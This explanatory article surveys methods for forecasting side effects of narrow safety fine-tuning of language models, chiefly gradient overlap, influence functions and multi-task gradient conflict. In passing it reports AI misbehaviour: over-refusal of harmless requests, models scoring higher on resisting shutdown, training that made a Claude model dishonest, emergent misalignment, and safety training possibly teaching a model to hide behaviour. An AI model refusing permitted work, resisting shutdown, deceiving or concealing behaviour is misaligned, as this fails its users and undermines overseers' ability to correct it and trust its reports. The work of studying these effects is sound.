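# Predicting side effects of narrow safety fine-tuning from gradient overlap between tasks

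## Narrow fine-tuning and its side effects

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, then train it further on smaller, chosen data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and turns down certain requests. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it is narrow when the data cover one task or one kind of behavior. Narrow fine-tuning often has side effects, which are changes in behavior that are neither demonstrated nor requested in the data.

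Researchers have tried several ways to forecast side effects. The one covered here, gradient overlap, is calculated on the model before fine-tuning. It measures how closely the direction in which the narrow task would push the model's weights matches the direction in which another behavior would push them.

### What a training run changes

The internal numbers are the model's parameters, and large models have billions. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did on an example. For ordinary text, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how much the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves each parameter a little in the direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step. It is usually the setting that matters most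 in an experiment, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from a company that offers fine-tuning.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes supervised training as working on single tokens, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and can also show the model what to avoid. Forecasters have less to measure in advance with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run. A supervised dataset exists in full beforehand, so anyone with the starting model can compute its gradient.

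Developers also choose how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains small added matrices, which takes far fewer computing resources. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher and tends to cause less forgetting of earlier abilities, though *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still treats the remaining losses as a serious problem. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT, a small and older language model, learned several tasks in a row and forgot 19.9% on average with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, the LoRA model finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%. A forecast for one training method may therefore not hold for the other, even on identical data.

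### Safety targets and what else they move

Narrow safety fine-tuning targets one behavior that developers consider dangerous or dishonest. The most familiar example is refusal training, which uses data that pair harmful requests with refusals.

Another target is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a test question from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments isn't a bold and smart move. One of the four replies praises the user's instinct, and the other three warn about the risk or suggest a more balanced portfolio. Training against sycophancy would reward cautious replies like these three.

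Developers may also try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons. This is called unlearning. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models. The models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security fell to about 30%, while their scores for general ability stayed at about 52%.

The unwanted results of such training fall into three kinds.

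The model may lose an ability. In an example from Kassem and colleagues, unlearning that targets biology also damages chemistry because the model uses shared internal features for both.

The trained behavior may spread to similar inputs. A model trained to refuse questions about making poisons might also refuse a parent who asks which cleaning products to keep away from a toddler. This is over-refusal, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 defines as refusing requests that are "not, on balance, likely to cause harm".

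Narrow fine-tuning may also shift the model's whole character. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues cite a model that was fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds and took on the persona of someone living in the 19th century, even in answers unrelated to birds. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples such as insecure code produces broadly harmful behavior, is another example.

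Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests for emergent misalignment can mistake lost ability for misalignment. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets that each increase one of eight target behaviors in a model. Many of these datasets read like ordinary training data. In a sample of 64, about two thirds raised the model's score for resisting shutdown, whatever behavior the dataset was meant to produce. They think the likely reason is that the starting model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with those questions. The higher scores may therefore partly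 reflect the loss of this habit rather than a change in the model's character.

Almost any fine-tuning shifts many behaviors a little, so studies also have to decide how large a change must be to count. Ye and colleagues required the behavior's rate to rise above the range of statistical error around the starting model's rate. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test. They also fine-tuned each model on harmless questions and answers, on topics such as astronomy or music theory, and counted a failure only if it grew by more than the drift this harmless training caused.

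### Forecast, attribution and explanation

Papers on side effects use the word "predict" loosely. It is clearer to separate three activities by what a researcher must have in hand.

A forecast uses only what is available before the run: the starting model, the training data and some way of testing for the behavior in question. Chen and colleagues' forecaster fits this definition. It takes a model, a dataset and a type of failure, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning would meaningfully increase that failure. It uses four signals. Two come from a language model that reads the dataset and rates how coherently the examples push toward the failure and how broadly they push toward misbehavior in general. The other two are how often the failure appeared in earlier runs and how often the starting model already picks the bad answer. Earlier runs on other models are allowed because they end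 before the new run begins. Gradient overlap is also a forecast if the researcher computes it on the starting model and doesn't take the examples of the other behavior from the fine-tuned model.

Attribution starts with a trained model that has misbehaved and tries to identify which training examples were responsible. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collected harmful answers from models already trained on insecure code, then checked whether the gradients of the insecure examples aligned with the gradients of those answers. This comparison could not be made before training because the harmful answers did not exist yet, but a forecast uses the same calculation. In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues scored training examples against an existing collection of unsafe answers and, before training began, removed the 20% that matched most closely.

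Explaining why a side effect occurred usually requires both the starting model and the finished one, and ideally an experiment that alters the supposed cause to see whether the side effect changes with it. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training a model on a few examples must alter its outputs elsewhere if the parameter changes that fit those examples also affect its responses to other inputs. Keeping the parameter changes small does not prevent this. In their experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, the amount of spillover followed the overlap in parameter changes and had little to do with how similar the inputs were. The theorem explains why outputs change and gives a minimum size for the change, but it does not predict whether the model will become ruder, more timid or worse at chemistry.

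A paper's title is not a reliable guide to whether its method can predict side effects before fine-tuning. The subtitle of the paper by Kassem and colleagues refers to predicting side effects, but the method finds them by comparing the internal activity of the starting model with that of the fine-tuned one. It doesn't require the fine-tuning data and can be very useful for auditing a finished model, but it can't provide a warning before training. The test for each result in the following sections is therefore whether someone could have made the calculation before the run began.

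Even an ideal forecaster would get some cases wrong. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not produce the same side effect when they repeated the fine-tuning. But 72% of the datasets, all found by training one small model, raised the target behavior in all five other models they tried, which suggests that much of the information a forecaster needs is in the data. The share fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess, where a forecast would help most.

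### How to read the scores

Most forecasting results are reported as an AUC, which measures how well a score ranks cases. Suppose a forecaster assigns risk scores to five datasets. The two that later cause the side effect scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful dataset has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reddy and colleagues likewise use AUC as the chance that a random insecure-code example scores above a random secure one.

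Plain accuracy can mislead when side effects are uncommon. In Chen and colleagues' test set, only about 22% of cases turned out badly, so a forecaster that always answered "no side effect" would be right about 78% of the time while missing every side effect. Their own forecaster reached an AUC of 0.801, but AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. When they gave the same four signals to a leading language model, its AUC was nearly as high, at 0.785, but its probabilities were considerably further from the actual outcomes.

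Correlation is useful when the outcome is an amount rather than a yes or no. It ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. If four datasets have overlap scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and refusals rise by 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points after training on them, the correlation is +1. If the rises are instead 2, 6, 4 and 8, it drops to +0.8. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of about that strength, +0.79, between their rating of how broadly a dataset pushes toward misbehavior and the number of different failures that appeared after training.

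### The cost of finding out afterwards

Although developers can train a model and test it instead of forecasting side effects, tests cover only the behaviors that someone thought to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) concerns a different technique, which alters a model's internal activity, but there too, a side effect is visible only where the affected behavior can appear. One dataset from Ye and colleagues consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies, which a developer would discover only by criticizing the model.

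Reading the data does not help much either. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read datasets and pick the behavior each would cause from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets caused several of the listed behaviors. A leading language model scored 86%, though a good part of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown" so often.

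To use gradient overlap, someone must still think of the other behavior and write examples of it. But each check could take little enough compute to run over a long list of behaviors. Reddy and colleagues computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in one training dataset in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

According to Lambert, building a language model often takes millions of dollars in data and computing. A single narrow fine-tune costs much less, but a mistake can mean repeating later stages of training too. Repairs are also risky. Chen and colleagues point out that repeated rounds of safety training can fit the model to the particular tests that exposed the problem, and may even teach it to hide the behavior.

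Anthropic encountered this kind of side effect with its Claude models. It found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty, so it removed that training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending-machine business, the dishonest conduct did not reappear, but Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it ended the simulated year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

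A forecast can take much less time than the fine-tuning run it replaces. In one case in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), forecasting took 449 seconds on a single processor, while fine-tuning took 2,519. The forecasts were rough, though. For another model, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for a behavior that reached 63.4% after training, which is accurate enough to warn of a problem but not to estimate its severity.

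## How a training step on one task changes another

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to refuse harmful requests but worries that this will affect its answers to chemistry questions. Task A is the refusal data, and task B is a collection of chemistry questions with good answers. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two tasks' losses on the starting model. Training on A moves the parameters against g_A, which changes B's loss. For a small enough step, a forecaster can calculate that change from just the two gradients and the learning rate.

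### The first-order rule

One step of plain gradient descent on A subtracts η × g_A from the parameters, where η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate. Multiplying each entry of g_B by the distance its parameter moves, and adding up the results, gives

change in B's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The expression in brackets is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A step on A lowers B's loss if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. The rule is symmetric, so at the same learning rate a step on chemistry would affect refusals exactly as much as a step on refusals affects chemistry.

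The gradient of a dataset is the average of its examples' gradients, so a dataset's overlap with B is the average of its examples' overlaps. This average can be near zero even when two groups of examples have large, opposite effects on B. The effects cancel if training mixes the groups evenly, but if someone later drops one group, the other's effect on B is no longer offset.

The rule can be very accurate for single steps. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to read handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. They used low learning rates, which makes the approximation more accurate, and they recomputed the gradients during training, whereas someone forecasting side effects before training has only the starting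 model's gradients.

### Curvature and the size of the step

The rule treats g_B as fixed while the parameters move, but g_B moves too. The Hessian of B, written H_B, is a table of second derivatives that describes how fast each entry of g_B changes as each parameter changes. Including it gives a better approximation:

change in B's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½η² (g_A · H_B g_A)

If a model has only two parameters, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), the dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so the two tasks are in mild conflict. If H_B is 4 times the identity matrix, B's loss curves upward equally in every direction. Then g_A · H_B g_A is 4 × (9 + 1) = 40, half of which is 20. The table shows the result for two learning rates, and also for g_B reversed to (1, −2), which makes the overlap +1.

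| Overlap | Learning rate | First-order term | Second-order term | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.002 | +0.012 |
| −1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| +1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| +1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

At the lower learning rate, the overlap predicts the direction correctly in both cases. At the higher one, curvature dominates, and B gets worse even when the gradients agree. When they agree, the effects of overlap and curvature cancel at a learning rate of 0.05. Upward curvature adds to B's loss whichever way g_A points, which is one reason aggressive fine-tuning can damage abilities that don't conflict with its data.

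The problem remains at a low learning rate because a run consists of many steps. If g_A stayed constant, ten steps at 0.01 would move the parameters to the same point as one step at 0.1, and B's loss would again rise by 0.3. Multiplying the first-order estimate for the first step by ten gives a rise of only 0.1.

The second-order term can be computed without writing out the full Hessian, which has far too many entries in a large model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a known method for multiplying a Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. A forecaster could therefore compute H_B g_A once and check whether the second-order term is small at the planned learning rate.

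Overlap is also local, meaning it describes only one setting of the parameters. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single parameter θ and two losses, (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the gradients point in the same direction. At θ = 5, between the two minima, they point in opposite directions, even though the tasks have not changed. How much overlap changes during real fine-tuning is an empirical question, addressed later.

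### Which sign is a warning

When the overlap is positive, training on A lowers the loss on B, which makes B's sample responses more likely, and when it is negative, training on A makes them less likely. Whether that is good or bad depends on which responses the forecaster put in B.

Negative overlap is a warning sign when B contains responses the developer wants to keep, such as correct chemistry answers, and positive overlap is one when B contains responses the developer wants to avoid. Reddy and colleagues used the second kind of B when they filtered training data by its overlap with unsafe answers.

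Some side effects can be checked using examples of either the wanted or the unwanted behavior. To check for over-refusal, a forecaster could pair harmless questions with helpful answers and look for negative overlap, or pair the same questions with refusals and look for positive overlap. The two checks can disagree because the helpful answer and the refusal can both become more likely while other responses become less likely. It is safer to subtract the helpful-answer overlap from the refusal overlap. If the loss is summed over tokens, η times this difference is the first-order change in the log odds of that refusal against that answer.

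### Dot product or cosine

The dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones. In the worked example, the lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is −1/√50, or about −0.14.

The dot product is the right measure of a plain gradient step's effect, since a longer gradient moves the model further. But it has a serious flaw as a way to compare training examples. In *LESS*, which selects training data by gradient similarity, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer and found that short answers had longer gradients. Ranking by dot product therefore favored short examples, and models trained on the selected data did markedly worse, so the researchers switched to cosine similarity. *Unlearning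 Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes a related problem, which is that a few outlying examples with very large gradients can receive too much credit.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients leaves out their size, which affects how severe a side effect will be. If the model already fits the fine-tuning data well, the gradient on that data is tiny, and a training step would do little damage to chemistry performance even with a cosine of −0.5. It makes sense to report both the cosine, to compare directions, and the dot product, to estimate the size of the change.

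A cosine between two gradients can look small but still be much larger in magnitude than chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, so a cosine of −0.14 is unremarkable. In 8,192 dimensions it is 0.011, so a cosine of −0.14 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. With a billion parameters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.00003.

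The cosine expected from random directions is probably too easy to exceed, because gradients from real text aren't random directions. Two unrelated tasks in the same language and chat format will share some of what training would adjust, which could give them a clearly nonzero cosine with no side effect worth reporting. A fairer baseline is the cosine between A and a range of tasks that training on A is known not to affect, measured on the same model.

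### What Adam changes

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. This roughly equalizes the step sizes of different parameters. On the first step there is no history to average, so each parameter moves by about the learning rate, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

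Using Adam instead of plain gradient descent can reverse a forecast. In the worked example, g_A = (3, 1), so plain gradient descent moves the first parameter three times as far as the second. Adam's first step would use only the signs, (1, 1). The dot product of (1, 1) with g_B = (−1, 2) is +1, whereas the raw gradients gave −1. With the same model and data, a step on A therefore lowers B's loss to first order instead of raising it.

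For Adam, the correct calculation is thus the dot product of g_B with the update Adam would make, instead of with g_A. But that update depends on running averages from earlier steps, which haven't happened yet. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) use the sign of the gradient to approximate Adam's update early in training, and report that fine-tuning with signs alone performs comparably to Adam. Xia and colleagues instead get the averages from a short warm-up run, usually on a random 5% of the data, so their score depends on a little training as well as the starting model.

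Xia and colleagues compared the three versions by using each to choose 5% of a pool of training data, after a warm-up that covered the whole pool. Averaged across three benchmarks, models scored 50.5 when trained on data chosen with the full Adam update, 49.7 with raw gradients, 47.8 with signs and 46.0 with random selection. Matching the optimizer was only slightly better than using the raw gradient, and the sign approximation was worse than ignoring Adam. The reversal in the two-parameter example is possible in principle, but these results give no reason to think it is common.

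### What the overlap contains

A dot product of two gradients gives no clue to why two tasks affect each other. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of a training step into parts. They consider a model that trains on one prompt, x_u, with target response y_u, and then look at its predictions on another prompt, x_o. For a single token the decomposition is

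change in log-probabilities on x_o ≈ −η 𝒜(x_o) 𝒦(x_o, x_u) 𝒢(x_u, y_u)

A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

The rightmost term, 𝒢, is the error on the training example, which is the model's predicted probabilities minus a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A larger error gives the example a stronger effect on the model.

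𝒦, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the gradients of the logits on x_o and the gradients of the logits on x_u. It relates a training step on one prompt to the resulting change in the logits on the other. If the two prompts rely on different parameters, 𝒦 is near zero and training on one has little effect on the other.

𝒜 converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability rises only if its logit change exceeds the probability-weighted average change across all tokens.

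Suppose a model can begin its answer with only "Sure" or "Sorry". On a question about making poison, it gives "Sure" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, and the training target is "Sorry", so the error 𝒢 is (0.8, −0.8). On a parent's question about which cleaning products to lock away, it gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%. If the learning rate times the kernel equals 0.1 times the identity, a training step on the poison question changes the logits on the parent's question by a tenth of the error, with the sign reversed. The logit of "Sure" falls by 0.08 and that of "Sorry" rises by 0.08. Converted from logits to log-probabilities, this is a rise of 0.144 for "Sorry", which takes the chance of a refusal from 10% to about 11.5%. With a kernel one tenth as large, the chance would rise to only about 10.1%.

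Once the model in the example refuses the poison question 99% of the time, the error shrinks to (0.01, −0.01). Each further step then has one eightieth of the original effect, even if the kernel hasn't changed.

For two prompts with target responses, the dot product of their loss gradients equals the error on one, times the kernel, times the error on the other. A low dot product can therefore mean either that the model treats the prompts as unrelated or that it already gets one of them right. The two cases lead to different forecasts. If the starting model already refuses nearly every harmful request in A, the first steps will change little, but training on harder examples may still affect how the model responds to harmless requests. The cosine of the two gradients helps distinguish these cases because it cancels the overall size of the errors.

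For longer responses, the effect on each token of the observed answer is the sum of the effects of all the tokens in the training answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives the full derivation and first tests the framework on handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed how it classified a 0.

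The thesis also reports experiments on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples of prompts with preferred answers. Rephrased versions of the trained answers became more likely early in training and less likely later, while scrambled, ungrammatical versions became less likely throughout. The thesis attributes this to two effects. Training on an answer initially raises the probability of similar answers too, but this effect weakens as the error on the trained answer shrinks. Because probabilities must sum to one, training also lowers the probability of everything else. A forecast from the first step would have had the wrong sign for the rephrased answers by the end of the run.

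Malladi and colleagues give two conditions under which a calculation with the starting model's kernel can stand in for a whole training run. Each step must be small enough for a straight-line approximation of the model's outputs to hold, and the gradients of those outputs must stay about the same as before training. They tested this on 14 language tasks and found that the kernel often described training well when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. Filling in a missing word is much closer to what the model originally learned than writing a long refusal is.

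*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a weaker condition, which Ren and Sutherland checked for language models, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during training. If this condition holds, measurements on the starting model could still show which behaviors training will affect most, even where they don't accurately predict how much each one will change.

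Computing the full kernel for a language model isn't practical because, as Xia and colleagues note, it requires gradients for every token in a vocabulary of about 32,000, at every position in every training text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of over-refusal, therefore considers only the first token of the answer, arguing that it largely determines whether the model will refuse. The paper also reduces the kernel to one number, its overall size divided by the size of the kernel between the observed prompt and itself. This number measures how strongly two prompts are linked, but it has no sign, so a forecaster still needs the errors to predict which responses will become more likely.

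### A lower loss may leave the answers unchanged

The analysis so far predicts loss, but developers care about what the model writes. The two don't always change together, because what the model writes depends on how likely each response is relative to the alternatives. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1% to 1%, the loss on that refusal drops a lot, from 6.9 to 4.6, but a model that always picks the most likely response will still never refuse.

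Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of ordinary instructions and refusals. The probability that it would give a stock refusal to a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training. They argue that such a model is more fragile, even if it still answers normally, because a small disturbance could make it start refusing. On this view, a change in loss is an early warning even when behavior doesn't visibly change, though a developer who counts refusals would call it a false alarm.

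The way the loss is calculated also creates a gap between the loss on B and what the model writes. During training and when the loss on B is measured, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. A model can therefore become much better at predicting the fortieth word of a refusal without ever producing the first. Averaging the loss over tokens widens this gap, because the opening words contribute little to the average for a long answer.

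The sample responses also cover only a few of the many ways to express a behavior. Fine-tuning might make the forecaster's five written refusals less likely but some other refusal more likely.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gradient similarity matters for ordinary abilities. For each of five target tasks, they sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the task, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Training on groups with gradients closer to the target's reliably produced a lower loss on the target's sample answers. It also tended to produce better test scores on four of the five tasks. Similarity based on the text alone was barely related to the loss.

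Yet in the closest of the ten groups, the examples chosen by text similarity gave better test scores than those chosen by gradient on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. With newer models, gradient similarity still tracked the loss but predicted test scores less consistently. The gradients came from a method with a warm-up run, which gave them an advantage over a forecast from the untouched model. Nayak and colleagues tested for abilities rather than side effects, but a forecaster of side effects who has predicted the loss also has to show that the loss predicts the behavior.

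### TracIn and influence functions

Two well-known attribution methods grew out of the same gradients, and papers on side effects borrow from both.

TracIn, a method from Garima and colleagues, measures how much each training example changes the loss on one test example. Each time a training run uses a given example, TracIn records how much the test loss falls, and the total is that training example's influence. In the ideal version, which updates the model on one example at a time, the influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in test loss. If a run takes the test loss from 2.0 to 1.5, they add up to 0.5. Garima and colleagues call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents.

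Recording every step is impractical, so TracIn applies the first-order rule at a few saved checkpoints. At each one, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the training and test gradients, and it adds up the results. To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues mislabeled 10% of a set of training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while two rival methods found fewer than half. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

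When the starting model is the only checkpoint, TracIn becomes gradient overlap. Garima and colleagues note that the formula also applies to examples outside the training data, where it estimates the effect they would have had. A forecaster wants this estimate for a dataset nobody has trained on yet, but lacks the later checkpoints. Checkpoints from another run only partly solve this problem, because they depend on the data used in that run.

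Influence functions answer a different question: how would the test loss change if a training example counted slightly more and training then ran to completion again? Koh and Liang's formula is

influence = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian of the whole training loss. The sign runs the opposite way from TracIn's. A negative result means that giving the example more weight would lower the test loss.

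The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, because parameters can move further in those directions before the loss on the rest of the data rises much. This can reverse the sign of the plain dot product. Suppose the training gradient is g_A = (3, 1), the test gradient is g_B = (−1, 2), and the training loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The plain dot product is −1, but g_B · H⁻¹ g_A = −3/10 + 2/1 = +1.7. The influence is the negative of this, −1.7, so more weight on A would help B after full retraining, although a single step on A hurts it.

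Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple digit classifier. Their derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss and training that has reached its minimum. A language model about to start narrow fine-tuning is far from the minimum for the new data, and the developer doesn't plan to retrain it from scratch. The first-order rule is a more direct way to forecast the coming steps.

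Reddy and colleagues dropped the inverse Hessian because they wanted only to rank examples and considered plain gradient similarity sufficient for that. But the inverse Hessian can change the order of examples as well as their scores, as the two-parameter case shows.

### Making gradients small enough to store

For a model with seven billion trainable parameters, one example's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so the gradients of a million examples would take up 14 petabytes. A forecaster who needs only the average gradient of task A can keep a running total, but comparing individual examples requires compressing their gradients.

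The usual way to shrink gradients is random projection, which multiplies each one by the same large matrix of random numbers and reduces billions of entries to a few thousand. Individual entries lose their meaning, but dot products between projected gradients equal the original dot products on average. The projection also adds noise. With d entries left, the error in a small cosine is typically about 1/√d. For 8,192 entries, that error is about 0.011, which is too large to detect a true cosine of 0.005.

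Xia and colleagues shrank the gradient by training only LoRA matrices, which made it less than 2% of the size of the model, and then projecting it to 8,192 numbers. In a single run at each size, the average benchmark score after selecting data this way was 49.7 with 8,192 numbers and 48.4 with 1,024, against 45.2 for random selection, so most of the benefit remained at the smaller size. However, selecting the best few percent of a large pool tolerates more error than a forecast that depends on the sign of a weak overlap.

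Newer methods avoid building the full gradient. In most layers of a language model, an example's gradient is a sum of products of two much shorter lists: the numbers that enter the layer, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that leave it. Projecting both lists before multiplying them gives a small table. Reddy and colleagues use a 32 by 32 table, or 1,024 numbers per layer, then approximate it as the product of one column and one row, which leaves 64 numbers to store. *LoRIF* (2026), whose method they simplified, reports that this last step alone cuts the data a computer has to read by a factor of about 40.

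Reddy and colleagues also calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, which cut the running time by about 92%. To check the quality of these gradients, they tested whether gradient similarity could identify the math questions that a model got right only after training. The AUC was 0.684 with four blocks and 0.65 with two. Using six or eight blocks improved it little.

Using a smaller model to compute the gradients also saved time, but Reddy and colleagues judged that it reduced quality too much. Xia and colleagues used gradients from one model to choose training data for another. Data chosen with Llama 2 worked well for Mistral, a model from another family, but data chosen with the small Pythia models did no better than random data for Llama 2. These results favor computing the gradients for a forecast on the model the developer intends to train.

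## Gradient conflict between tasks trained together

Multi-task learning trains one network on several tasks at once, usually by minimizing the sum of their losses. The tasks share most of the network, though each may have its own small output layer. Sharing can improve performance on every task, but sometimes the network does worse on a task than if it had trained on that task alone. This is called negative transfer, and much of the research on comparing tasks' gradients came from attempts to prevent it.

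In joint training, every task contributes to the updates, so if training on task A makes the model worse at task B, training on B can repair the damage. But in narrow safety fine-tuning, where a developer might train only on refusals, there is no chemistry gradient to offset any harm to the model's chemistry performance.

### Dropping or projecting away the conflict

In 2018, Du and colleagues looked for a way to tell when an auxiliary task, which researchers add to training only because it might help the main task, starts to do harm. They used the sign of the cosine between the two tasks' gradients as a switch. At every training step, their method works as follows:

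1. Calculate both tasks' gradients for the parameters they share.
2. If the cosine is zero or positive, update those parameters with the sum of the gradients.
3. If the cosine is negative, leave out the auxiliary gradient and use only the main one.

They tested the switch on pairs of image classes, where recognizing one class was the main task and recognizing the other was the auxiliary task. Cosines were mostly negative for dissimilar pairs, such as Komodo dragons and traffic lights, and higher for similar ones, such as trimarans and catamarans. Joint training on a dissimilar pair hurt accuracy, and the switch eventually restored it to the level reached by training on the main task alone. But the switch didn't start blocking the auxiliary task until around step 15,000, possibly because the cosine was so noisy.

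Noise can also cause false alarms. In a simple grid game, the auxiliary signal came from a teacher that played perfectly, so the learner should always have followed it. But the learner did worse with the switch than when it added the two gradients.

Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their method still reaches a minimum of the main loss, but the proof doesn't cover how long that takes. They also point out that a negative cosine at one step doesn't mean the auxiliary task will slow down training as a whole.

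Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, defined two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. They wanted to improve all the tasks, so instead of dropping one, their method, PCGrad, removes only the part of each gradient that points against another task's. If A and B conflict, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

where |g_B| is the length of B's gradient. It does the same for g_B and adds the results. With more than two tasks, it checks each gradient against the others in random order.

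In the two-parameter example from the previous section, g_A = (3, 1), g_B = (−1, 2) and the dot product is −1. PCGrad changes g_A to (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with g_B is zero, and changes g_B to (−0.7, 2.1). The combined update is (2.1, 3.5), compared with (2, 3) for the plain sum.

The plain sum already has a positive dot product with both gradients (9 with g_A and 4 with g_B), so a small joint step lowers both losses even though the tasks conflict. The PCGrad update equals 1.1 g_A + 1.2 g_B. With two tasks, the projection reweights the tasks at each step, so a developer might get much the same benefit by choosing better fixed weights.

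Yu and colleagues expected gradient conflict to be harmful when it coincided with a large difference in gradient size and high curvature, but not by itself. Under these conditions, the larger gradient dominates the step, and curvature causes its task to improve less than expected and the other task to worsen more. They proved that a PCGrad step can then do better than a plain one if the learning rate is high enough. In their experiments, PCGrad did substantially better than earlier methods, with a gain of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task reinforcement learning.

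*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and relies on the random order of its projections to work well. The paper suggests that this reliance is a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

### Plain training with better tuning

A more damaging criticism came from comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply minimizing the sum of the losses. They gave plain training the standard techniques for preventing overfitting, in which a network fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. They also selected each model on one set of held-out data and reported its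 results on another, whereas several earlier papers had reported results on the same data they used for selection.

No specialized method consistently beat plain training across the supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks tested. On a benchmark with two digit-recognition tasks, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped after ten runs of each. Most of these methods also need a separate gradient for every task, so the time and memory they need grow with the number of tasks.

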